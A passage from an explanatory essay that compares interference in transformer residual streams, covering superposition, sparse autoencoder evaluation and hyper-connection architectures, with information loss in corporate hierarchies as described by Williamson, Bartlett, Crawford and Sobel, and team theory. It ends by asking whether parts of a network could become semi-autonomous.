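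A good reconstruction also doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the true feature directions. Shi and colleagues review an experiment in which researchers generated vectors from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, then trained autoencoders with the same number of features on those vectors. Two common types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but came close to only three of the true directions. When some features occurred much more often than others, these types matched 7–9% of the directions, almost all for the most frequent features. Another type recovered 99.9% of the directions in the first setting, so the result depends heavily on the method. Researchers don't know the true directions in a real model, so they can't tell which method succeeded.

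The usual quality scores can also be misleading. In one test, a language model had to predict from a written description when a feature would be active. Trained autoencoders scored 0.90, while versions with part of the network left at its random starting values scored 0.87. Some stricter tests do distinguish them. In one, researchers changed a few features to try to control how GPT-2 Small chooses between two people's names, and random directions did markedly worse than learned ones.

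Autoencoders are easier to check on models trained on chess games, because the state of the board is known. The best autoencoders scored 0.48 on a test of how well single features captured properties of the board, while probes trained to find each property directly scored 0.98. The model clearly held the information, so most of what the autoencoders missed was due to the autoencoders themselves.

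Even the size of the missing part is a poor guide to its importance. Shi and colleagues describe a report on proprietary models that split the vectors for various concepts into a small component, chosen for its influence on the words the model was likely to produce, and a remainder. The small component accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. When the researchers swapped it for the same component of another concept, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the remainder instead, this happened in only 5%. Nobody seems to have replicated these results, but they suggest that a reconstruction could miss a few percent of the variance and lose either almost nothing or most of what matters for behaviour.

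Shi and colleagues distinguish several claims about features, from the weak claim that a vector contains some information about a property to the strong claim that a feature explains how the network computes its answer. Researchers need the features' true directions to calculate cross-talk, but few of the standard tests check these directions. It isn't enough to show that a property can be predicted from the vector or that pushing along a direction changes the output.

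### What is unmeasured in frontier models

There seems to be no published estimate of how much of the loss in the largest current models comes from interference. It is also unknown how many features are active in the stream at once, how strong the cross-talk is compared with the signal at a typical neuron, and how much of the cross-talk later layers remove. Without this information, the tables of false readings and misses for a 4,096-dimensional stream are only illustrations.

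The method used on the one-layer model would take a huge amount of computation at this scale. In the one-layer model, estimating whether a single virtual weight was helpful or harmful could take a billion tokens of text, and the number of virtual weights between two layers grows with the square of the number of features. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they were training feature dictionaries with tens of millions of features and feared that they would eventually need billions. Ten million features in each layer give 100 trillion virtual weights, and a billion in each give a million trillion.

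Some measures are easier to compute, such as how often two features are active together or how much a connection usually contributes. They can help to find the connections that matter most, but they don't show whether a connection helps or harms the model. We also can't assume that the balance in the one-layer model holds in larger ones, because a wider stream makes typical overlaps smaller, but a larger model probably represents more features and may use more of them at once. Comparing the losses of models with different widths doesn't require identifying their features.

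## What happens when the shared channel is made wider

If crowding in the residual stream does much harm to a model's predictions, widening the stream should improve them, even if the model does almost no extra computation. An ordinary transformer doesn't allow this test, because the width m also sets the size of every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. Mak and Flanigan (2025), in *Residual Matrix Transformers*, calculated that doubling the width of a model shaped like GPT-2 Medium doubles its parameters and raises its computation per token by about 94%. A wider model may therefore predict better for reasons unrelated to interference. To address this, researchers have worked out how quickly the loss should fall as the stream widens if interference were the cause, and have built transformers whose stream can grow while nearly everything else stays fixed.

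### How loss should fall with width

Larger language models predict text better, and their loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. Shi and colleagues list these laws among the phenomena that researchers have tried to explain by superposition. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) note that when features far outnumber dimensions, the average squared overlap between their directions is about 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, or width. The squared error from cross-talk is proportional to the squared overlap, so doubling the width should halve the error. They argue that a language model's loss behaves in nearly the same way as long as the overlaps are small.

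"Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling" measures how loss changes with width in toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, using a training rule that either shrinks the feature vectors or pushes them towards length 1. When the rule shrinks them, a network of width m stores roughly the m most frequent features and drops the rest, so the loss depends on how often the dropped features occur. If the i-th most frequent feature occurs in proportion to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1). For α = 1.2, doubling the width cuts the loss by only 13%.

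When the rule favoured length 1, the networks stored all the features, with overlaps between them, and the loss fell roughly as 1/m for many distributions of feature frequency. It fell faster only when a few features were far more frequent than the others. The loss also grew in proportion to the average number of active features, as one would expect if cross-talk caused it.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the output head, the matrix that turns the final stream into a score for every token. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. They fitted the loss with

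L = C/m^a + L₀

where L₀ covers whatever does not depend on the model's size, such as the unpredictability of text. The exponent a came out at 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width cuts the size-dependent part of the loss by about 47%. DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling study implies a similar exponent, 0.88 ± 0.06.

These exponents are close to the predicted value of 1, but they don't show that interference is the cause. The overlap measurement is weak evidence because random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. It also covers only the output head, not cross-talk between attention heads and MLPs in the middle of a model. Wider models in these families are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues expect depth to account for a similar share of the size-dependent loss. They also mention a rival theory, in which loss falls as 1/m because many parts of a network do the same task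 and their independent noise averages out. They think that theory applies mainly to networks with more capacity than their task needs.

### More room with the same computation

Mak and Flanigan's Residual Matrix Transformer comes closest to widening the stream alone. It replaces each token's vector with a matrix M. To write a message x, which has 64 entries, a component multiplies it by a learned vector w, called a key, and adds the resulting matrix to M. To read, a component uses a key of its own, r. Leaving aside the usual rescaling, the result is

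rM = Σₚ ⟨r, wₚ⟩xₚ

This has the same form as the earlier formula for cross-talk, with keys in place of feature directions. Longer keys can be closer to perpendicular to one another. They make the matrix M larger, but an attention head still receives vectors of 64 numbers, and the components' main computations stay the same size.

Mak and Flanigan trained six such models, each about the size of GPT-2 Small, with streams of 384 to 4,096 entries. The largest and smallest differed by less than 1% in parameters and computation. Loss on held-out text fell with every increase in stream size. The 4,096-entry model reached the 768-entry model's final loss with 23% less computation and 25% fewer training tokens. The redesign alone made almost no difference, since with 768 entries, the same as GPT-2 Small, the new design had a training loss of 3.42, compared with 3.43 for an ordinary transformer.

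The output head of every model in this series takes at most 768 numbers as input, however large M is, so a larger M can't give the tokens' output directions more than 768 dimensions. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from something other than the overlaps that Liu and colleagues measured. Less interference between components is a plausible source, but the length of the keys also affects how strongly signals and gradients pass through the network at the start of training, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The models are also small. In a comparison of larger models, with about 300 to 400 million parameters, the new design took 7.2 seconds per training step, compared with 4.1 for an ordinary transformer.

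### Several copies of the stream

Larger models have used a different method, which Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, developed at ByteDance. The model keeps n copies of the stream, x₁ to xₙ, all of which start as the token's vector. Each attention or MLP step F reads a weighted sum of the copies, u, and the copies then change as follows:

u = Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ

xᵢ′ = Σⱼ Hᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢF(u)

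The model reads from the copies using the weights a, writes to them using the weights b, and mixes them using the matrix H. It learns all three, and in the main version they also vary from token to token. Because u has the ordinary width m, the component's own computation stays the same. In a model with about a billion parameters, using four copies added only 0.03% to the parameter count.

| Copies of the stream (1B model) | Loss |
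|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 2.811 |
| 1, with learned weights | 2.819 |
| 2 | 2.802 |
| 4 | 2.781 |
| 8 | 2.778 |

Using four copies of the shared channel lowered the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model from 2.581 to 2.559. Zhu and colleagues also tested a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. With four copies, it learned 1.8 times as fast, and its score on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions, rose from 41.8% to 47.8%.

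At larger scales, the mixing can make training unstable because its effects multiply from layer to layer. In a model with 27 billion parameters, Xie, Wei and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek found that the combined mixing could amplify a signal almost 3,000 times (*mHC*, 2025). They then required the entries of H to be non-negative and each row and column to add up to 1, so that mixing only averages the copies. This reduced the largest amplification to about 1.6. With four copies, the loss was 0.021 lower than in an ordinary transformer, and training took 6.7% longer. Scores rose from 43.8% to 51.0% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and from 59.0% to 63.4% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. DeepSeek's V4 model uses this design, according to *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* (2026).

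Enlarging the whole model helps far more than widening the stream alone. Zhu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model is twice as wide and twice as deep as their smaller one and has about six times as many parameters. Its loss is 0.230 lower than the smaller model's, whereas adding a second copy of the stream to the smaller model lowered its loss by only 0.009. Most of the benefit of a larger model therefore seems to come from its additional computation and the wider components that read from the stream, and little from the additional storage alone.

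### Where the gain comes from

The copies are sums of what earlier steps wrote, so the vector that a component reads is also a weighted sum of those outputs:

u = Σⱼ cⱼΔⱼ

In an ordinary transformer, every cⱼ is 1. With several copies, each component can have its own set of weights. The features in u overlap as much as before, because u still has m entries. But a component can turn down outputs it doesn't need, which also reduces their cross-talk, and turn up an old message that has become weak relative to the rest of the stream. With a single copy, turning down a message for one component also turns it down for every later one, which may be why learned weights did not help when n was 1.

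Zhu and colleagues' experiments suggest that this selective reading matters more than storage. In one version, they kept four copies but fixed the reading and mixing weights, so that each component read only one copy and the components took the copies in turn. The loss was 2.802, a gain of only 0.009 out of the full 0.030. Adding learned connections without adding width would be another way to separate the two effects. *Frac-Connections* (2025) describes such a design, which splits the ordinary stream into parts instead of copying it.

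Researchers have also disagreed about which of the learned weights matter. When Xie and colleagues fixed the reading and writing weights and let the model learn only H, without the averaging constraint, they still obtained 0.022 of a total gain of 0.027. They concluded that exchange between the copies was critical. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, tested the same question in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters:

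| Design | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 1.678 |
| Learned reading and writing, no mixing | 1.660 |
| The same, with DeepSeek's constrained mixing | 1.659 |
| The same, with unconstrained mixing | 1.657 |

Zhang and colleagues found that either learned reading and writing or unconstrained mixing was enough to match DeepSeek's design, so mixing added little once the model could learn how to read and write. Both methods let different components read different weighted sums of earlier outputs, which would explain why one can replace the other. In DeepSeek's design, the copies start out identical, and averaging identical vectors doesn't change them, so mixing has no effect until the learned writing weights make the copies differ.

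The gain could also come from easier training. Zhu and colleagues explain it by a trade-off in ordinary residual connections. In some designs, the gradients that train the early layers fade on their way back through the network, while in others, deep layers receive nearly the same input as their neighbours and contribute little. With several copies, the inputs to neighbouring layers were less similar, and the 7-billion-parameter model trained without the sudden jumps in loss seen in the ordinary one. These observations don't rule out less interference, but they show that the loss could fall without it. To find out whether interference fell, someone would have to measure cross-talk at individual neurons in models with and without the extra copies.

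### Wider access to the stream

Going from four copies to eight barely helped the billion-parameter model. Four copies may provide all the room the model needs. In *GHC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose instead that the way components read and write limits the gain. However many copies there are, every neuron or attention head in a layer receives the same weighted sum of m numbers, and the layer writes scaled versions of a single output to all the copies.

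Li and colleagues divided the heads or neurons of each layer into groups. Each group reads its own weighted sum and writes its own output, while the total computation in the layer's main matrices stays the same.

| Model | Ordinary | Copies, one shared reading | Copies, separate readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 430M | 2.071 | 2.035 | 2.016 |
| 4B mixture of experts | 1.926 | 1.907 | 1.886 |
| 13B mixture of experts | 1.705 | 1.690 | 1.678 |

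With separate readings, going from four copies to eight lowered the loss further, whereas the loss plateaued with one shared reading. So the models could still benefit from a wider stream despite the earlier plateau. Separate readings may not account for all of the improvement, because Li and colleagues also allowed negative reading weights, which lowered the loss even with a shared reading. Negative weights let a component subtract one copy from another and so cancel content it doesn't need.

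Li and colleagues describe another 2026 design, Attention Residuals, in which each layer uses an attention mechanism to choose how much to take directly from earlier layers' outputs, or from summaries of blocks of layers. Using every separate output instead of the block summaries brings only a modest further gain, which suggests that adding outputs together destroys little that later layers need. But the layer still combines what it retrieves into one vector of width m before processing it, so the features in that vector can still interfere.

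### From a gain to a capacity limit

The designs with several copies lower the loss by roughly 1–3%. A fall of 0.021, as in DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter model, means the model typically gives the correct next token about 2% more probability. The same change raised the BBH score by seven percentage points, so a small fall in average loss can matter a lot on particular tasks.

If the whole gain came from reducing interference, the simplest interpretation would be that crowding hurts performance, but only slightly. This would fit the one-layer model, where harmful interference weights do little damage. The gains in Li and colleagues' table also fit, since they shrink as the models grow, and larger models usually have wider streams. But those models also differ in structure, and Xie and colleagues saw only a slight decline in the relative gain between 3 and 27 billion parameters.

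The gain from a wider channel doesn't set a firm upper or lower bound on how much interference harms performance. The harm could be smaller than the gain, because selective reading and steadier training may account for much of the improvement. It could also be larger, because components still read through vectors of limited width and the output head is no wider than before. A model might also use the extra room to store features it previously had to leave out. The loss could then fall without any reduction in cross-talk, though the improvement would still reflect a shortage of capacity.

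When a wider stream doesn't improve a model, the result is also hard to interpret. Zhu and colleagues tried two older methods, AltUp and ResiDual, that also double the size of the stream with little extra computation. With either method, the model learned faster at first than the ordinary transformer but ended with a higher loss (2.827 for AltUp and 2.825 for ResiDual, compared with 2.811). The same model improved with two copies of the stream and learned weights, so these failures don't show that it couldn't benefit from a wider stream.

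## How summarized reports lose information, and how far the likeness holds

Information about an organization's daily work usually reaches the top through reports, and some of it is lost because each level shortens the reports it receives before passing them on. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, the economist Oliver Williamson (1967) used this loss to explain why firms do not grow without limit. His model uses a single number for the quality of communication between neighbouring levels, which makes it easy to compare with the layers of a network.

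### Control loss

Williamson defined control, α, as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. If α is the same everywhere, a firm with n levels has n − 1 handovers, and the control of the top over the bottom is

A = α^(n−1)

With α = 0.9, a firm with four levels carries out 0.9³, or 73%, of what the top level intends. A firm with seven levels carries out 0.9⁶, or 53%, although every manager gets 90% of what they want from the level below.

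*The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes Williamson's reasons. Each new level adds another person who has to understand a message and restate it, and each restatement changes it. The top manager's time is also limited, so if he was already fully busy, he can learn about a new division only by giving up some detail about the old ones. The instructions he sends down become less detailed for the same reason. Williamson called the combined effect control loss and held that it "will exist even if the objectives are perfectly consonant", though conflicting objectives make it worse. So training all of a network's parts on the same objective does not by itself protect them from this kind of loss.

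To see how control loss limits a firm's size, suppose each manager oversees s people. An extra level then multiplies the number of production workers by s but multiplies output only by αs, and the firm also has to pay more managers. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, gives the formula for the most profitable number of levels. Take a firm in which a worker costs 1 and would produce 2 without control loss, each manager oversees ten people, and each level earns 1.5 times as much as the one below. The most profitable number of levels is five when α = 0.9 and eleven when α = 0.95. Eleven levels would require ten billion production workers, so a small improvement in communication removes the limit in practice. Mookherjee also points out that the model takes α as given, without explaining where the loss comes from.

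Real firms do seem to have a limit. *Managerial Diseconomies of Scale* (Canbäck, 1997), which surveyed the research, reported that no company in the United States had more than ten levels of hierarchy. But it listed distorted communication as only one of four causes, along with others such as weaker incentives in large firms and managers who lose touch with the outside world. At the time, only about 60 works had dealt with the costs of size in any depth, and few had tried to measure those costs.

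### Retelling in a chain

Williamson based his argument about restatement on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. In a procedure Bartlett called serial reproduction, people passed a text or a drawing along a chain, and each person saw only the previous person's version. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and some opinions turned into their opposites. The participants often believed they had kept everything important. In one chain of eighteen people, a drawing of an owl became a recognizable cat.

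*Bartlett revisited* (2014) separates the effect of passing information on from the effect of recalling it repeatedly. Participants studied lists of related words, which tend to make people falsely remember another related word that was not on the list. The number of correct words stayed constant when the same person recalled a list several times, but fell markedly when each person passed the list to the next. The false words persisted equally in both conditions, so they made up a growing share of the list as it moved along the chain.

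These experiments do not give a value of α for a company. In *Misremembering Bartlett*, Ost and Costall (2002) argue that the experiments do not show that memory is inherently unreliable either, since Bartlett also recorded examples of detailed and accurate recall. People also retell familiar stories more accurately than strange ones. Bartlett's participants worked from memory, whereas a manager can copy a sales figure from a document.

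### Whether later levels can repair the damage

Multiplying the shares that survive each handover assumes that no later level restores what an earlier one garbled. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn defend this assumption with an example in which 90% of the instructions survive the first handover and 95% of those survive the second, so 85.5% arrive intact. They argue that it would be odd for the garbled 10% to reach the worker correctly.

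The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller had rejected this assumption in 1980. They described the message at one level as

X(L) = b·X(L+1) + μ(L)

where X(L+1) is the message at the level above and μ(L) is a new random error. They argued that effective monitoring could bring b below 1, and concluded that a firm could grow indefinitely without becoming less efficient.

Suppose X measures how far a message has strayed from the original, and each handover adds an error with a typical size of 1. If b = 1, nobody corrects anything, and the typical error after six handovers is √6, or about 2.4. If b = 0.5, each level removes half of the error it receives, and the typical error never exceeds 1.2, however many levels there are.

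Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that a copy would then have to be more faithful than what it was copied from, which monitoring cannot achieve. They are right about a reader who has only the copy, because the reader cannot recover information that the copy lacks. But managers usually have other information. A finance director can check a cost report with a misplaced decimal point against the bank statements. Whether errors accumulate therefore depends on whether each level has a second source. A component in a transformer often has one, because earlier messages are still in the residual stream when it reads a later message.

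Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also simulated repeated exchanges between one superior and one subordinate, both honest and competent. The superior gives orders, asks for information and bases her next orders and questions on the answers, with a little random garbling each time. In eight of ten runs, control was high for a while and then collapsed suddenly and permanently, because poor information led to poor questions, which brought in even poorer information. The collapse depended on an assumption that distortion grows disproportionately as the questions get worse. In an earlier version without that assumption, control varied but did not collapse. They acknowledge that the simulation proves nothing. It also relies on a loop that a single pass through a transformer lacks, since later layers cannot send anything back to earlier ones.

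### Conclusions without their evidence

A report can also lose information without containing any errors. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon described "uncertainty absorption", in which someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion.

For example, a regional manager might talk to twenty customers and report that sales should grow by about 5%. The estimate may be sensible, but head office can't tell from it that three customers are thinking of leaving or that most of the growth depends on one large buyer. If a second region's forecast relies on the same buyer, head office will count those orders twice. To check the figure, someone would have to go back to the customers. March and Simon noted that the person who absorbs the uncertainty gains influence, because everyone further up has to work from that person's conclusion.

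### Reports that serve the sender

So far, everyone in the chain has tried to inform the next person. A sender who wants a particular decision has a reason to slant the report, and a reader who knows this will trust it less. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of this problem in 1982.

Suppose a project's merit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Head office wants to give it funding equal to its merit, while the head of the division always wants 0.1 more. If head office believed whatever number she reported, she would add 0.1, so she can't credibly report an exact figure. The most informative report that she has no reason to falsify has only two grades, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". Head office responds with the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the merit is exactly 0.3, she wants funding of 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts. She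 prefers the lower amount when the merit is below 0.3 and the higher amount when it is above, so she gains nothing by choosing the wrong grade.

This report carries less than one bit, even though the division head knows the exact merit and the channel is perfect. She could report the exact merit if she and head office wanted the same thing, but she could not credibly convey anything if she wanted 0.25 more than head office did.

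Sometimes managers do not pass information up at all. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, studied this at a European consumer-goods company that in 2006 invited all of its employees, about 50,000 people, to submit ideas online. The system sent each idea to a middle manager, who could reject it, keep it for local use or pass it up to global superiors. An influential economic theory predicted that managers with more superiors would pass up more ideas, because someone above them would catch the bad ones.

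The data on 9,765 ideas showed the opposite. Each additional manager at the second-highest level of a business unit was associated with roughly 10% fewer ideas passed upward, after adjusting for the type and length of the idea, the manager's age and other factors. Hierarchy made no visible difference to the ideas that managers settled with colleagues of their own rank. The main weakness is that the company had only three main business units and the researchers measured hierarchy for each unit as a whole, so any other difference between the units could have produced the pattern.

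Reitzig and Maciejovsky then tested possible causes on 60 students. In each round, a student received ten ideas, could check six of them precisely, and decided which to send to one or two superiors played by a computer. When students paid a fee for every idea they sent, which stood for the trouble of dealing with further enquiries, adding a second superior reduced the number sent by about two per round. When they paid a penalty only for bad ideas, the reduction was about 0.1. Without a fee or penalty, a second superior made no significant difference. The researchers had set these charges so that students earned more by sending fewer ideas when there were two superiors. The experiment shows that people respond to such costs, but not how large the costs are in real companies.

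### Where the likeness holds and where it fails

| | Reports in an organization | Messages in the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Main loss | The writer leaves details out | Other active features overlap with the message |
| Route | Each level rewrites the report for the next | All later components read the same sum |
| Interests | The sender may want a different decision from the reader | Training adjusts sender and reader to reduce the same loss |
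| Access to the original | Usually possible, but takes time | Usually still in the sum, but later layers may have weakened or cancelled it |
| Asking for more | A manager can put any question to a subordinate | An attention head can look up earlier tokens, but no component can make an earlier one run again |

Williamson's formula assumes that information passes through a chain of handovers. If the same seven-level company kept every original report in a searchable archive, the top manager would depend on how well she could read one document instead of on six handovers. The residual stream is more like the archive, so the formula fits only results that a network computes in several steps. Even for those results, later layers may correct some of the errors, as Marris and Mueller thought monitoring could.

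Overlap also differs from omission because a better reader can sometimes remove the cross-talk it causes, whereas a detail that a manager has cut from a report is no longer in it. But networks omit information too. In a language model, an attention head copies only some of what one token's vector contains to another token's position, so its output resembles a summary. The original isn't lost, because heads in later layers can look up the same token again.

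The closest match to interference is the limit on the top manager's time. A manager who takes on more subjects knows less about each of them. Similarly, a component that reads a stream with more active features gets a noisier value for each. In both cases, information is lost because too much has to pass through a channel of fixed size, regardless of whether anyone wants to mislead the reader.

Strategic reporting has no obvious counterpart inside a network. Training adjusts every component's weights to lower one loss and gives no component a separate reward for influencing the others. This matches the case in Crawford and Sobel's model where sender and reader want the same thing. Over billions of examples, training also fits the components that read information to those that write it, whereas a new manager has to learn how optimistic each division's forecasts tend to be. Whether a trained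 component can still come to favour outcomes of its own is a separate question.

Uncertainty absorption does have a counterpart in neural networks. A neuron reduces thousands of inputs to a single number and writes only that number, so a later component can't recover the evidence from it. The component can often read the evidence directly if it is still in the stream, but only if training has given it weights that do so. A manager who sees a strange figure can call the factory and ask a question that nobody has asked before. A neuron reads the stream with the same weights on every text, so organizations may have an advantage in unusual cases, where interference is also likely to be worst.

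### Comparing the amounts

A written report seems to hold more raw information than a list of active features. English text carries roughly one bit per character, an estimate that goes back to Claude Shannon's experiments around 1950, so a page of 3,000 characters holds about 3,000 bits. Listing which 50 out of a million features are active takes about 780 bits, and recording the strength of each active feature on a 16-step scale adds another 200.

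But a network sends many vectors. The same page is about 700 tokens long, and a model with 40 layers produces a vector for each token at every layer, or 28,000 in all. At 780 bits each, they total nearly 22 million bits. That total is just as misleading, because the model computes all these vectors from the text. Once the model's weights are fixed, the vectors together can't contain more information about the page than the 3,000 bits in the page itself. The rest is repetition and consequences that the model has computed.

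A summary's usefulness depends on how much it keeps of the information that would change the reader's decision. If a factory's roof is unsafe and the page about it doesn't mention this, the other 3,000 bits don't help a manager decide whether to keep the factory open.

Williamson's α comes close to measuring this, since it is the fraction of intentions carried out, not of words passed on. The nearest equivalent for a network is the effect of interference on its predictions. The Transformer Circuits Thread study examined a one-layer model in which the harmful connections had about a thirteenth of the total effect of the helpful ones. The 10% lost at each level when α is 0.9 measures something different, and 0.9 is only an illustrative value. Nobody seems to have used the same method to measure the share of relevant information that arrives in a company and in a network.

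### Copies that share their internal states

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines a company in which AIs do all the work, including management. He contrasts it with Google, whose chief executive has to rely on filtered reports, dashboards and summaries. Patel's AIs would send each other latent representations (their internal vectors), much as the layers of a neural network already do. He expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again" as a result. He calls the essay casual speculation and says he is 25% sure that the essay as a whole roughly describes how such firms will work.

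The comparison with layers does not support a complete absence of miscommunication. Interference affects the information that layers read from each other, and their errors can matter, as when GPT-2 copied the wrong item from a long list. But the evidence from trained models is compatible with the claim if "approximately" allows for small average losses on ordinary text.

Another difficulty is that a network's layers train together, while separate models may represent information differently. The most direct way to share internal states is through the KV cache, where a transformer's attention heads store a key and a value for each token in a text. When processing later tokens, the heads use the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and copy information from their values. One instance of a model can pass this cache to another. According to *KVMARK* (2026), a receiver with the same architecture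 can then continue as if it had generated the contents itself, and the transfer preserves all the information in the sender's hidden states.

*Agent Primitives* (2026) sets a stricter condition, requiring both models to have the same weights and the same position encoding. Although models with the same architecture but different weights have caches of the same shape, the direction that marks a plural subject in one may mean something else in the other. Other methods send only hidden states. *Beyond tokens* (2026) describes these as less informative than the cache because they lack the keys needed to look back at earlier tokens.

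Patel's claim is closest to true when one exact copy passes its complete cache to another. The two are then more like one worker with a longer memory than two colleagues. But Patel's company would also include copies with different specialties. If further training changed their weights, their internal vectors would no longer match exactly, and something would have to translate between them.

The size of the cache is another obstacle. In Llama-3.1-8B, it takes up about 131 kilobytes per token at the usual 16-bit precision, or more than 90 megabytes for a page that takes 3 kilobytes as text. Developers therefore look for ways to shorten it. *KVMARK* describes a method that keeps only 10–20% of the token positions. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, train a small translator to send a summary of the information the receiving model lacks. In early experiments, this was more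 accurate than exchanging text and 8.5 times as fast. But shortening the message requires choosing what to leave out, which brings back part of the problem Patel hoped to avoid.

Results from other experiments are mixed. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) reports that a translated cache beat text in 33 of 36 combinations of tasks and model pairs, in a setting it calls context-unaware. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites a controlled study by Wenzel in which internal messages matched text but never did better. It also cites work by Zhang and Emu, who found that a system's accuracy doesn't reveal how much its internal messages contribute, so models can appear to communicate while little passes between them. *Draft-KV* (2026) likewise finds that existing methods leave a gap between the information a message contains and the information the receiver uses. Similarly,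 Tarasov and colleagues' model could reproduce a long text from a single vector but couldn't use the vector to answer questions, so communication can fail even when the transfer preserves every number.

Patel himself raises a doubt in a footnote, suggesting that AIs may want to keep communicating in discrete tokens because a narrow channel forces the sender to compress information into insight. If he is right, some of what a summary leaves out is no loss to the reader.

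### Models that write reports to each other

Today, instances of a model that work together mostly exchange text. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* calls text a lossy projection of a richer internal state and notes that the next model has no access to whatever is not put into words. This exchange resembles staff reporting to a manager much more closely than anything between the layers of one network does.

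Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, analyze a common arrangement in which several "worker" models each read a different part of a long document and send messages to a "manager" model, which gives the answer without reading those parts itself. They show that how much communication is needed depends on the task.

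If the question is whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, each worker can count the ones in their part and report a single bit, "odd" or "even". The manager combines these bits to get the exact answer. Any number of intermediate managers can combine reports in the same way, for example by turning two reports of "odd" into "even". The workers discard almost everything they read without losing any relevant information. Finding one entry in a long list is even easier, since only the worker who has it needs to report.

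For other questions, a worker can't write a good summary in advance. Suppose the manager wants to know who the friend of b's boss is. One worker has read that b's boss is a, and another has read that a's friend is c. The second worker can't know that the fact about a matters until the first has reported, so it would have to send everything it has read or wait for a follow-up question. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that the necessary communication grows with the number of such steps. Their tests of the protocols on trained language models agreed with the theory.

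These results assume that the workers report accurately. When language models repeatedly restate each other's output, the content can drift as it did in Bartlett's chains. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* describes systems that turn pictures into text and back again in a loop, and compares their drift with how people in a chain move a story towards what they already expect. But models don't always alter a story more than people do. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* compares chains of retellings and finds that people added more new material than ChatGPT did.

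## Whether the loss leaves parts of a network semi-autonomous

A regional office can be autonomous in three ways. It can act on private information, because it knows its customers better than head office does. It can act on its own criterion, and so choose differently from head office even if both know the same facts. And it can be hard to overrule, because head office's orders have little effect on what it does. These properties often occur together, but each can exist alone. For example, a night watchman who investigates a noise only he heard is acting on private information, but he wants what his employer wants and stops as soon as she tells him to.

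In a transformer, a part has private information if it uses information that the rest of the network can't read. It has its own criterion if it pushes the output towards outcomes that the rest of the network, given the same information, pushes against. It is hard to overrule if nothing that the rest of the network normally writes to the residual stream changes what it does. Interference could plausibly leave parts with private information, but a part also needs its own criterion to be a shard.

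### One goal and a bad channel

Team theory, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out in 1972, describes groups whose members share the same goals but have different information and can't easily pass it on. Such a team makes coordination mistakes even though its members' goals don't differ. For example, one member may order parts that another has already bought.

Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, analyze a company in which both the goals and the quality of communication can vary. Two managers choose product designs, a₁ and a₂, for their regions. Local tastes, θ₁ and θ₂, vary independently around zero, and each manager sees only their own region's. The first division's loss is

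(a₁ − θ₁)² + δ(a₁ − a₂)²

The first term penalizes a design that does not suit local tastes. The second term penalizes differences between the regions' designs, and δ is how much those differences matter. The second division's loss has the same form. The managers may care equally about both divisions or favour their own.

The table shows the losses under the model's decision rules in the extreme cases, with δ = 1. The losses are averages over all possible tastes, in multiples of the variance of tastes in one region.

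| Managers care about | Communication | Designs when tastes are 3 and 0 | Average total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both divisions equally | Perfect | 1.8 and 1.2 | 0.80 |
| Both divisions equally | None | 1 and 0 | 1.33 |
| Only their own | Perfect | 2 and 1 | 0.89 |
| Only their own | None | 1.5 and 0 | 1.50 |

When managers share a goal but can't communicate, each one's design depends only on local tastes, so an outsider might conclude that each cares only about their own region. One phone call would let them agree on 1.8 and 1.2, the best designs for the company. If they cared only about their own divisions, they would choose 2 and 1 after the same call, and more talking would not bring them closer to the company's best designs. The lack of communication doesn't give the managers separate goals, though in this example it does more damage than separate goals would.

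A related question is whether parts must drift apart without a central controller. Alonso and colleagues studied a company with two divisions, each run by a manager. They found that if the managers share a goal, they report truthfully, and the company does equally well whether they or headquarters make the decisions. If each manager gives their own division somewhat more weight than the other, up to about 61% of the total, it is better to let the managers decide, however important coordination is. As coordination becomes more important, the managers listen to each other more carefully, but they exaggerate more to headquarters because they expect it to impose a compromise. Giving headquarters the decisions is better only when the managers strongly favor their own divisions and coordination matters a lot.

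In 1923 Alfred Sloan, the president of General Motors, set up a committee where engineers from different divisions exchanged information, while the division managers kept their authority. This allowed the divisions to coordinate without central decisions. A transformer has no central controller, but that does not make its components semi-autonomous if they all contribute to one goal.

### How much weight a noisy report deserves

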